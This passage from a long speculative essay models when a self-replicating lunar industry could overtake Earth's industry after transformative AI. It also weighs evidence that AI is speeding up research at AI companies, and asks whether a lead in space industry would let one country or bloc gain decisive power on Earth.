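Those parts could still delay the final doublings. Even at 99.99% closure, doubling from 500 TW to 1 PW would add about 60 billion tonnes of equipment and need 6 million tonnes of imports. If capacity doubled yearly, that would be more than twice what rockets could land in a year at the middle rate. Either the launch industry would have to grow further or closure would have to be slightly higher.

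### The inputs that change the date most

The next table changes one input at a time, starting from the middle case of year 24.9 with a single delivery.

| Input | Middle value | Favourable value | Crossover, year | Unfavourable value | Crossover, year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space doubling time | 1 year | 3 months | 10.0 | 3 years | 64.8 |
| Development delay | 5 years | 2 years | 21.9 | 15 years | 34.9 |
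| Seed | 1 GW | 10 GW | 21.6 | 100 MW | 28.3 |
| Ground ceiling | 1 PW | 100 TW | 21.6 | 6 PW | 27.5 |
| Earth's doubling time | 2 years | 3 years | 24.9 | 1 month | 24.9 |

The doubling time in space affects the date by far the most because it applies to all 20 doublings, while a tenfold error in the ceiling, the seed or the launch rate shifts the date by only about three doublings. Better estimates of how fast a lunar factory could copy itself would therefore help much more than better estimates of how much land solar panels could cover.

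The delay makes up a larger share of the wait as growth gets faster. It accounts for a fifth in the middle case and would account for half if space industry doubled every three months.

Space would overtake Earth at around year 6 if we combine all the favourable values except the larger seed, and after year 80 if we combine the corresponding unfavourable ones. Both results are unlikely, since every estimate would have to be wrong in the same direction, but the range is wide enough that quoting the middle case on its own would be misleading.

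All of these cases hold the doubling time constant, which is probably pessimistic. If the first doubling in space took a year and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, 19.9 doublings would take 8.8 years instead of 19.9, and crossover would come in year 13.8. By then the doubling time would have fallen to about seven weeks, so this result depends on lunar industry being able to keep improving that much.

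### How a slower Earth brings crossover forward

A political cap brings crossover forward because space industry has less to overtake, and slow growth on Earth has a similar effect. Suppose governments kept robots out of most industries, so that world energy use continued to grow at 1.3% a year, while industry on the Moon started with a 1 GW seed in year five and doubled every year. By the second formula, crossover would come in year 19.7, at only 26 TW. If energy use on Earth instead doubled every ten years, crossover would come in year 21.4, at 88 TW.

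In these examples, industry in space grows at the same rate however fast Earth grows, so it overtakes a slower Earth sooner only because Earth has less industry. A slower Earth would probably also be worse at launching the seed. Landing a 1 GW seed requires putting about 480,000 tonnes into low Earth orbit, around 200 years of launches at SpaceX's recent pace. If the smaller launch industry delayed the seed by five more years, that would cancel nearly all of the gain.

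*Which occurs first*, a forum post, describes a bet that depends on the same kind of mismatch. The poster expects humanity to use 17 exawatts, about a hundred times the sunlight that reaches Earth, before real GDP rises fivefold. At the historical US growth rate of 3.2% a year, a fivefold rise takes about 51 years. In the middle case, space industry would reach 17 exawatts in year 39, after 34 doublings from 1 GW.

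One commenter objected that building anything on that scale would itself expand the economy far more than fivefold. That seems right for any sensible measure of output, but real GDP may not be a sensible measure here. According to a footnote in Epoch AI's essay on AI futurism, real GDP growth could fall during full automation, even when anyone would intuitively call the growth explosive. The bet is therefore partly about how statisticians would weight cheap new goods. Another commenter asked for a model that joined Earth's economy to construction in space, centred on mining Mercury. The formulas above are a simple version that starts on the Moon, but they leave out trade between Earth and space.

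### Estimating the development delay

The delay is the least researched input. In the same essay, which gives their own views rather than those of Epoch AI as a whole, JS Denain and Anson Ho argue that people have thought hard about how good AI might get but hardly at all about how difficult particular technologies are to develop. They cite the researcher Ajeya Cotra's claim that a fast-evolving AI civilisation would probably develop near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology within a year or two. Denain and Ho find it quite plausible that AI would improve very quickly once it automated AI research. But the further claim that enough excellent AI workers could then build almost anything in a couple of years assumes that a shortage of good workers is the main thing holding technology back.

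They propose choosing a technology and defining it concretely, stating what the AI can do and how much AI there is, and then estimating how long development would take or what it would cost. Studies like Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for Mercury come close to this, but they show that a design is physically possible without estimating how quickly AI workers could develop and build it.

Denain and Ho answer the objection that such exercises never work by citing two successes. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket first left the atmosphere. Arthur C. Clarke was about 19 years ahead of the first satellites to relay signals reliably around the world. Denain and Ho admit that they picked these examples to support their case. A list of failures would include O'Neill's space colonies, which nobody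 has built. Tsiolkovsky and Clarke also predicted what was possible but not when it would happen, while the crossover model has to include a date.

Their answer to the objection that nobody can model a superintelligence is more useful here. An analyst can assume a billion AIs that only match top human experts. If those could build something within a few years, smarter ones could too. Applying this to a lunar seed gives an upper limit on the delay.

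The target for such an estimate might be a 1 GW lunar industry of 120,000 tonnes that makes 99.99% of its own parts by mass. The AI assumption might be a million AI workers, each as good as a human expert, with robots that can do what technicians do. For the time, a starting point is the 12 years that Metzger and colleagues' six generations of lunar machinery would take. More workers can speed up some of that, such as design and programming, but not the rest, such as waiting for a bearing to wear out in dust. So:

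delay = 12 years × (share AI can speed up/speed-up + share it can't)

If AI made two-thirds of the work ten times faster, the delay would be 12 × (0.067 + 0.333), or 4.8 years, close to the middle estimate of five. If AI did that work instantly, the delay would still be four years. To cut the delay to two years, AI would have to speed up at least five-sixths of the work.

Nobody has measured these shares. Robots could raise the first share by running thousands of tests at once in vacuum chambers, since most of the wait in ordinary engineering comes from building one prototype, breaking it and building the next. The 12 years is also a weak baseline, because the two-year gap between generations was an assumption of the model. But the calculation does show that anyone estimating the delay should look for the longest chain of tests in which each depends on the result of the one before.

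### Evidence on takeoff speed

Takeoff speed affects the crossover date by changing the delay and how quickly the doubling time falls. The available evidence comes from AI companies studying their own research, so it is about software, and no comparable figures exist for factories run by robots.

The most thorough outside look so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had access for 11 weeks to staff and internal data at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks nearly twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* puts the measured speed-up at 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) on Anthropic's version of an index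 that combines many benchmarks. METR's own range is wider, from 1.3 to 3, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in research and is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause it.

This figure warrants caution. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement.

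Anthropic's staff reported much larger gains, estimating in informal polls that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR reasonably gave these answers very little weight, because respondents put little effort into them and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up a whole company by the same factor. In May, METR (2026) had similarly criticized a survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports, citing its small sample, its framing and the difficulty of judging such gains accurately.

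Anthropic has also tried to measure how much of its research its models direct, and in September it put the share at about a quarter (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). This share is hard to convert into a speed of research, because a project that Claude leads might still wait for people or computing time.

OpenAI's figures are more detailed. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, estimated how often agents finish tasks on their own. The rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours,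 and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

An intern that fails at about two-thirds of day-long tasks when working alone needs a lot of supervision, so the September claim depends heavily on the words "under human direction". The agents' performance was also uneven: they succeeded at 79% of the jobs that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement may reflect changes in which tasks researchers delegated.

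According to the same article, researchers credited people with all the central ideas they named behind GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, researchers who work on early training said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Those working on later training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas.

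The effect on OpenAI's overall progress looks smaller than at Anthropic. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that OpenAI's version of the same type of index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. That is about 17% faster than Epoch AI's estimate for the whole field since late 2024, which is 14 points a year. The two companies' figures aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic's is relative to its own past and includes unreleased models. Still, only one company shows a doubling of research speed, which is a reason for caution in extrapolating from it.

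### Whether faster research feeds on itself

A one-off doubling of research speed would halve design time but bring no further speedup. An intelligence explosion requires each improvement in AI to bring the next one sooner, and whether that happens depends on how quickly research gets harder.

Suppose each doubling of AI ability doubles the speed of research. If the first doubling takes a year and every doubling needs the same amount of research, the second takes six months and the third takes three. Infinitely many doublings would fit into two years, so something else would eventually have to limit progress. If each doubling instead needs twice as much research as the last, the extra speed only offsets the extra difficulty, and each doubling still takes a year. If the research needed grows faster than that, progress slows even though AI is doing more of the work.

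One year of data from one company can't distinguish these cases. According to Infobae, METR found no sign of major obstacles in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it has no confidence in that conclusion because its understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times during the assessment.

Forecasters read the evidence differently. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, where AI develops its successors by itself, less than a year away. He also notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher is March 2028. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had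 already shortened its estimates in the spring. Its lead forecaster moved the median date for AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028.

Takeoff might begin around these dates, but how fast it would go is a separate question. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, written in 2025, divides the path into milestones, from an AI that can do the job of the best human coder to one that is vastly better than the best human at every cognitive task. It estimates how long each step would take people without AI, then adjusts for the help they would get from AI. A step that would take people ten years would take five at the doubled pace METR measured, and one at a tenfold pace. At the present speed-up, takeoff could therefore last many years. Forecasts of a fast takeoff depend on the speed-up continuing to grow.

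Forecasts of industrial growth also depend on how advanced AI is at the starting point. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) originally predicted that physical capital probably would not double every month soon after AI matched human workers, the rate a single company would need to outgrow everyone else. According to a later note in the text, the right starting point is the more advanced AI that would exist just after a software intelligence explosion, which makes very fast doubling more plausible.

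The same correction would shorten the development delay. AI that can do most research may well exist years before robots can do nearly all physical work. Engineers could use it to design lunar machinery and begin testing before robots were good enough to staff the factories. If three years of a five-year programme were complete when transformative AI arrived, the delay would be two years and crossover would move from year 24.9 to year 21.9. The longer robots lagged behind AI researchers, the more of the programme would be complete by year zero.

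## Judging whether a larger space industry would bring power on Earth

In the middle case, space industry overtakes industry on Earth about 25 years after transformative AI. Its owner would have more industrial capacity than everyone on Earth combined, but the machinery would be on the Moon or farther away, and most of it would be making more machinery. Whether that would give the owner power over people on Earth depends on how much of the output those people could use or would have to fear. Overwhelming power of this kind is usually called a decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in 2014 as a lead big enough for complete world domination.

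### What could reach the ground

Space industry could affect people on Earth through computation, energy, goods or force. The use of force raises military and political questions that remain open, as do satellites' vulnerability to attack, missile defence and the danger of relying on beamed power.

The results of computation are the easiest product to send to Earth, because a laser or radio link can carry them. If an AI worker needed 1,000 watts, about the power of one modern AI chip, a petawatt in orbit would run a trillion of them, or 125 for each person alive. They could write software, design drugs and direct robots, but the laboratories and robots would have to be on the ground already. A rival with 10 TW of its own data centres would still have ten billion AI workers, more than the human labour force. The extra workers would probably be most valuable in research, where better ideas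 could improve everything else their owner had on Earth.

Beaming power from space would save little land compared with solar power on the ground, because it needs a large receiver. In a US government design from the late 1970s, a satellite would have beamed 5 GW of microwaves to an oval field of antennas about 10 by 13 km across. That is roughly 50 watts per square metre, barely more than the 40 that Binder's solar film would deliver, although crops could grow under an open mesh of antennas. Beamed power would also add heat. If waste heat had already stopped industry on Earth from growing beyond 1 PW, every watt from orbit would have to replace a watt generated on the ground. The owner of the satellites could take customers from other suppliers but couldn't increase the total power used on Earth.

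A space industry would deliver goods to Earth slowly. Ships carry about 12 billion tonnes of cargo a year. Bringing that much from the Moon in 100-tonne loads would take nearly four landings every second, and the cargo would release about 23 TW of heat as it slowed down, more than humanity's present energy use. Light, expensive products such as chips would be a better use of the landings.

### Counting only what Earth can use

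A simple test is to count space industry only to the extent that its output is useful on the ground:

usable capacity = capacity on Earth + usable share × capacity in space

Suppose one country has 400 TW of industry on Earth and its rivals have 600 TW between them. The country also owns all industry in space, which has just reached 1,000 TW. Its total is 1,400 TW, more than twice that of its rivals. But if people on Earth can use only 10% of the space output, its usable capacity is 500 TW, still less than its rivals have. It needs a usable share of 20% to match them.

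A low usable share seems to cause only a short delay. If the share is 10%, space industry has to be ten times as large to have the same effect, which takes 3.3 more doublings. In the middle case, that moves the date when it matches Earth from year 25 to about year 28. A share of 1% moves it to about year 32.

These dates assume that the usable share stays constant as space industry grows, which is unlikely. If governments capped beamed power at 100 TW, the usable share would fall from 10% when space industry reached 1 PW to about 1% at 8 PW. Computation has no such fixed limit, but its usefulness also depends on how much equipment on the ground can act on its results.

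Sending output to Earth also slows growth in space. If the owner of a lunar industry diverted half of its surplus to Earth from the start, the 20 doublings to 1 PW would take 40 years instead of 20. An ambitious owner would therefore send very little to Earth for the first two decades. Until then, the industry would bring its owner little influence, except through other people's expectations of what it would become.

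### How one bloc could outgrow the rest

An economic lead might bring dominance without conquest. In August 2025, Forethought published Tom Davidson's essay on whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world. He calls it speculative and sets aside the possibility that other countries would intervene by force. He makes one argument about growth in general and another about resources in space.

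Economies with the same doubling time keep the same relative size. Davidson expects the feedback between output and robot labour to make growth superexponential, meaning that the growth rate itself keeps rising. If the growth rate rises with an economy's size, the larger economy grows faster and the gap widens.

He illustrates this with a formula for the output Y after t years, where Y₀ is the starting output and k sets the speed:

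Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Under this formula, the growth rate is k times current output. Energy use stands in for output here. Suppose that two blocs don't trade or share technology, and that the larger uses 12 TW, or 60% of the world's 20 TW, while the smaller uses 8 TW. If the larger bloc starts by growing 20% a year, the smaller one starts at 13%. The formula gives infinite output after five years, so it can only describe the period before something stops growth. The table shows the larger bloc's share when the world reaches each of the earlier ceilings. In the last two columns, there is a limit on how fast either bloc can grow.

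| World energy use when growth stops | Larger bloc's share, no speed limit | Doubling at most every six months | Doubling at most every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 TW | 81% | 81% | 80% |
| 1 PW | 98% | 96% | 85% |
| 6 PW | over 99% | 97% | 85% |

The first column is too optimistic for the larger bloc, which would have to double every two weeks by the time the world reached 1 PW, and every two or three days by 6 PW. The middle column is more believable, and the larger bloc's share still rises from 60% to 96%. But if nobody could double faster than once a year, that share would never exceed 85%. Davidson's argument therefore requires growth to be fast as well as accelerating.

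When other countries can trade with each other, a country or trading bloc needs over half of world output to be sure of outgrowing them. The United States has about a quarter, and the other three-quarters would outgrow it if they traded with each other and excluded it. Davidson thinks the country that leads in AI could get more than half. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. Eight times a quarter would exceed total world output, so his figure makes sense only if the eightfold rise applies to the ratio of US output to everyone else's, which would go from 1:3 to 8:3. The United States and its allies together already have more than half of world output.

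However, no country can make everything it needs. Cutting off trade would force even the leader to rebuild industries such as the production of chip-making machines, which the Dutch company ASML dominates. Davidson supposes that a sudden break would cut everyone's output to a third, so a leader that started with over half of the total would still be ahead. Recovering would take 1.6 doublings, or about 19 months if output doubles yearly and seven weeks if it doubles monthly. A leader might accept that delay, withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get better terms. The argument's weakest assumption is that the cut would be equal for everyone, since a leader with the best AI but few factories could easily lose more than its rivals.

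Davidson also considers whether some members of a winning group might refuse to start for fear of being outgrown next. If 51 people out of 100 with equal wealth could outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. He doesn't find this very persuasive, because a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and a national government could stop half of its own economy from breaking away.

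### Whether rivals could copy the leader

The objection Davidson takes most seriously is technological diffusion, the spread of the leader's technology to others by trade, copying or theft. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States in the 20th century partly because they could adopt inventions that others had already developed. Technology also spreads between AI companies. When OpenAI announced its o1 model, a published graph of how performance improved with more computing was enough to make similar systems much easier to build. Rivals can also train their models on the output of any AI that is for sale, and engineers can take apart a robot to learn how it works.

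Companies in the leading country would also have strong reasons to spread the technology. AI can supply the thinking, but most of the world's factories, workers and raw materials are in other countries. Davidson expects American AI systems to direct German workers in German factories, because the gains would be very large and AI companies would compete for them. The first advanced robots would then be in Germany, and they would build the next generation there. To prevent this, the leading country's government would have to forbid profitable sales for years.

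He thinks that might happen if a small group seized power and used obedient AIs to run the state, or if the United States and its allies extended their current chip export controls to outgrow authoritarian countries. He concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the world, but only with a concerted effort to stop diffusion, and he is unsure whether any country would make that effort.

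A reply to Forethought's essay on the forum LessWrong disputed that so much effort would be necessary. It argued that leaks and spying happen at human speed, so they wouldn't become a hundred times faster if the leader's technology advanced a hundred times faster than normal. This is a good point about spies, since rivals who took six months to copy a technology would be 50 years behind at the normal rate of progress. It is a weaker point about products on open sale, and rivals would have their own AI to study whatever they obtained.

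It may be more useful to treat diffusion as a fixed delay. If rivals can copy everything six months after the leader does it, and are otherwise equal, the leader's industry is about 1.4 times the size of theirs when industry doubles yearly and 64 times when it doubles monthly. Diffusion therefore limits the gap, but the gap is small only if growth is fairly slow.

Space industry would be easier to guard than industry on the ground. The Moon has no foreign factories, so the leader's companies wouldn't need foreign partners to expand there. Rivals couldn't buy a lunar machine and dismantle it, though they could still steal the designs.

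Davidson considers the extreme case of a single AI company that has no serious competitors and acquires $1 trillion of physical capital. If it kept its monopoly for another nine months and its capital doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion, compared with about $400 trillion in the rest of the world. If its capital doubled every year instead, it would need to keep its monopoly for almost nine years to match the rest of the world. He considers this possible but unlikely, since a government would have strong reason to step in.

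### Taking resources in space

Once the leading country reaches the limit of growth on Earth, other countries can catch up. The resource argument in Davidson's essay is that the leader could prevent this by using its temporary lead to claim unowned resources, above all the sunlight that misses Earth.

How much power a country would gain from space industry depends on whether it could take more than its share of the resources there. A country with 60% of world output might get 60% of the resources in space, leaving its share unchanged, especially if its rivals understood the stakes and raced to claim the rest. Even so, expanding into space could make a lead permanent. If a country had 90% of world output because its technology was ahead, others would eventually learn the same technology and catch up. If it had claimed 90% of the solar system by then, they would have little room left to grow.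 Davidson leaves open whether the first country to arrive could claim much more than its share.

Sunlight would stay plentiful for a long time. At 25% efficiency, an industry that had reached 1 PW could double about 36 more times before it used all of the Sun's output. But good places to start, such as the sunny, icy sites near the Moon's poles, are scarce. The first to arrive could occupy the best of these, and latecomers would have to build elsewhere on the Moon or go to Mercury.

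The law on claiming sites and resources in space is unclear. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty forbids countries from claiming territory there, while a 2015 US law lets American companies own what they extract. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends starting early on a legal framework for property claims on resources beyond Earth. Countries might find it easier to agree on a treaty dividing up sites before anyone knows who will arrive first.

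A permanent lead is also harder to achieve than the argument suggests. With yearly doublings, those 36 doublings would take 36 years, and a rival could overtake the leader in that time. Suppose the leader has four times as much industry in space as its rival, but the rival's industry doubles every 0.9 years instead of every year. The rival would catch up in 18 years. A lead becomes permanent only when the resources run out, or when the leader can keep others away from them.

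### Whether the contest would end on Earth

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum divides the contest for control of the long-term future into three stages: Earth, the solar system and the galaxy. On this view, if nobody wins on Earth, someone could still win by being the first to surround the Sun with solar collectors, because a small head start grows into an enormous one.

Replies to the post, including one from Davidson himself, argued that the contest would probably be over before then. Davidson wrote that Earth has so much room for growth that superexponential growth would bring a decisive strategic advantage without anyone going to space, so the space stage might not matter much. He called this his current guess and said it might be wrong.

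Whether expansion into space could decide the outcome depends on the ceiling on industry on Earth. Under a ceiling of 1 PW or more, the larger bloc ends up with at least 96% of that industry in the table above, provided that growth can reach six-month doublings and the others can't copy its technology. It would then have won before expanding into space. Under a political cap of 100 TW, the larger bloc gets only about 80%. Its rivals would still have nearly as much industry as the whole world has today, so expansion into space could decide the outcome. Governments that capped industry on Earth to prevent one bloc from dominating might therefore shift the competition to the Moon.

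What limits industry on Earth matters, as well as how high the limit is. If the limit is land, the smaller bloc keeps its own deserts and can fill them with solar panels later. If it is waste heat, all blocs share one limit, and the first to grow could use most of it. The others could then expand only by overheating the planet or persuading the leader to cut back.

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind the AI 2027 scenario, made a related objection to the same post. Anyone who can build a self-replicating industry in space can presumably build one on Earth too, so everyone with the technology would already be racing to expand at home. He argues that waiting a year would be like the United States deciding not to grow for a century, and that no country with the technology would allow a one-year gap to open because it would be decisive.

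Kokotajlo is probably right that industry on the ground would come first, since robots there can work in air, have spare parts nearby, and don't need to be launched by rocket. Whether his claim about the gap holds depends on how fast industry grows. A one-year gap means a twofold difference if industry doubles every year, which is much less than decisive, but a 4,096-fold difference if it doubles every month. A side that wants to avoid a gap could also still fall behind if only the other side has worked out how to build the machines.

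The post's author replied that a country trailing on Earth could switch to investing in space while the leader concentrated on growth at home. That is possible, but in the middle case the trailing country would have to survive about 20 years as the weaker power before its industry in space was as large as Earth's.

### A two-year lead

Being larger often amounts to being ahead in time. In the example of the two blocs, the smaller one reaches each level of energy use two and a half years after the larger one.

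Suppose two countries each use 10 TW and each have room for 500 TW, for a combined total of 1 PW. One starts its industrial explosion two years before the other. While both are growing, the leader's advantage is 2^(lead time/doubling time). That is 2², or fourfold, if industry doubles every year, and 2²⁴, or about 17 million-fold, if it doubles every month.

The larger number could never occur on Earth, because each country can grow only fiftyfold there. The leader would reach that limit in 5.6 months and then stop growing on Earth. The table shows both countries' growth on Earth until it ends, and then their growth in space. Each country lands a 1 GW seed in space after a development delay, which is five years from the start of its own industrial explosion in the yearly case and two years in the monthly case.

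| | Doubling every year | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|
| Lead if growth had no limit | 4 times | 17 million times |
| Largest lead on Earth | 4 times | 50 times |
| Leader reaches its ceiling | year 5.6 | month 5.6 |
| Rival draws level on Earth | year 7.6 | month 29.6 |
| Leader's seed starts in space | year 5 | month 24 |
| Leader's space industry when the rival's seed starts | 4 GW | 17 PW |

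In the yearly case, the leader never has more than a fourfold advantage. On the ground, the advantage begins to shrink in year 5.6, when the leader stops growing there, and is gone two years later. By then the leader has a seed in space, where the fourfold advantage continues. But the leader's 4 GW in space is tiny compared with the 1 PW on the ground, so the advantage would make little difference on Earth until about year 25.

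In the monthly case, the leader is 50 times larger than its rival for about a year and a half, before any industry exists in space. If that lead is enough to dominate the rival, space industry doesn't matter. If the leader doesn't use its lead to dominate, the rival catches up on Earth in month 29.6, but the leader's seed, which landed in space in month 24, keeps growing and passes 1 PW in month 44, four months before the rival's seed starts.

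Monthly doubling in space is faster than even the fast estimate of one doubling every three months. With three-month doublings, a two-year lead would make the leader's space industry 256 times as large as its rival's. But if the leader had no seed in space when its rival drew level on Earth, both would start the next stage as equals.

### How rivals could respond

A rival country that starts two years late could catch up by landing a larger seed, which is easy if space industry grows slowly and very hard if it grows quickly. If space industry doubles every year, the rival would have to land 4 GW instead of 1 GW. That means about 480,000 tonnes of machinery and 19,000 Starship flights, which would take ten weeks at the middle estimate of 100,000 flights a year. If it doubles every three months, the rival would need a 256 GW seed and 1.2 million flights, which would take about 12 years at the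 same rate. At the high estimate of 2.5 million flights a year, those flights would take six months, by which time the leader's industry would have doubled twice more.

The size of a rival's industry on Earth matters less than one might expect, because launching a seed takes relatively little energy. The fuel to put a 1 GW lunar seed into low Earth orbit contains about 0.3 EJ, which a country with 100 TW of industry would use in less than an hour. Many countries could supply that much fuel after an industrial explosion, but fewer would have the rockets, since SpaceX dominates launches today. A larger industry on Earth mainly helps a country send a bigger seed and keep sending chips and other parts that factories on the Moon can't make. If one country can send a seed six times larger than another's, the other needs a head start of 2.6 doublings of its lunar industry to draw level.

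Starting in secret seems unlikely to work. Rivals could easily see the launches and tests required, since landing a 1 GW seed would take about 4,800 heavy launches and developing one would take years of tests on the Moon. A much smaller seed might escape notice, but it would need more doublings to reach the same size, which would give rivals longer to discover it.

Companies that already own mines, launch sites or power stations in space when transformative AI arrives could have an advantage unrelated to AI. Interest in this kind of advantage predates the current debate about AI. *Exponential industrialization of space* (2017), a short notice from the US Air Force's Air University, claimed that exponential growth of industry in space matters more than combat lasers and hypersonic fighters. The notice is evidence of what some military planners thought, but it is too short to show that they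 were right.

The size of this advantage depends on what the early owners have. If a company had a 100 MW lunar industry when transformative AI arrived, and new robots immediately let it grow by itself, doubling every year, it would reach 1 PW in year 23.3. A rival that landed a self-growing 1 GW seed in year five would reach 1 PW in year 24.9. The company's industry would be about three times as large as the rival's, so the rival could cancel the lead by landing a 3 GW seed instead. If the company started with 1 GW, its lead over the 1 GW rival would be five years, or 32-fold. But an industry that needed human operators and regular deliveries from Earth couldn't grow this way, and its owner might have to replace most of the machines first. The owner's experience of what breaks on the Moon would probably be worth more than the equipment, because that knowledge comes from long tests that AI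 can't easily shorten.
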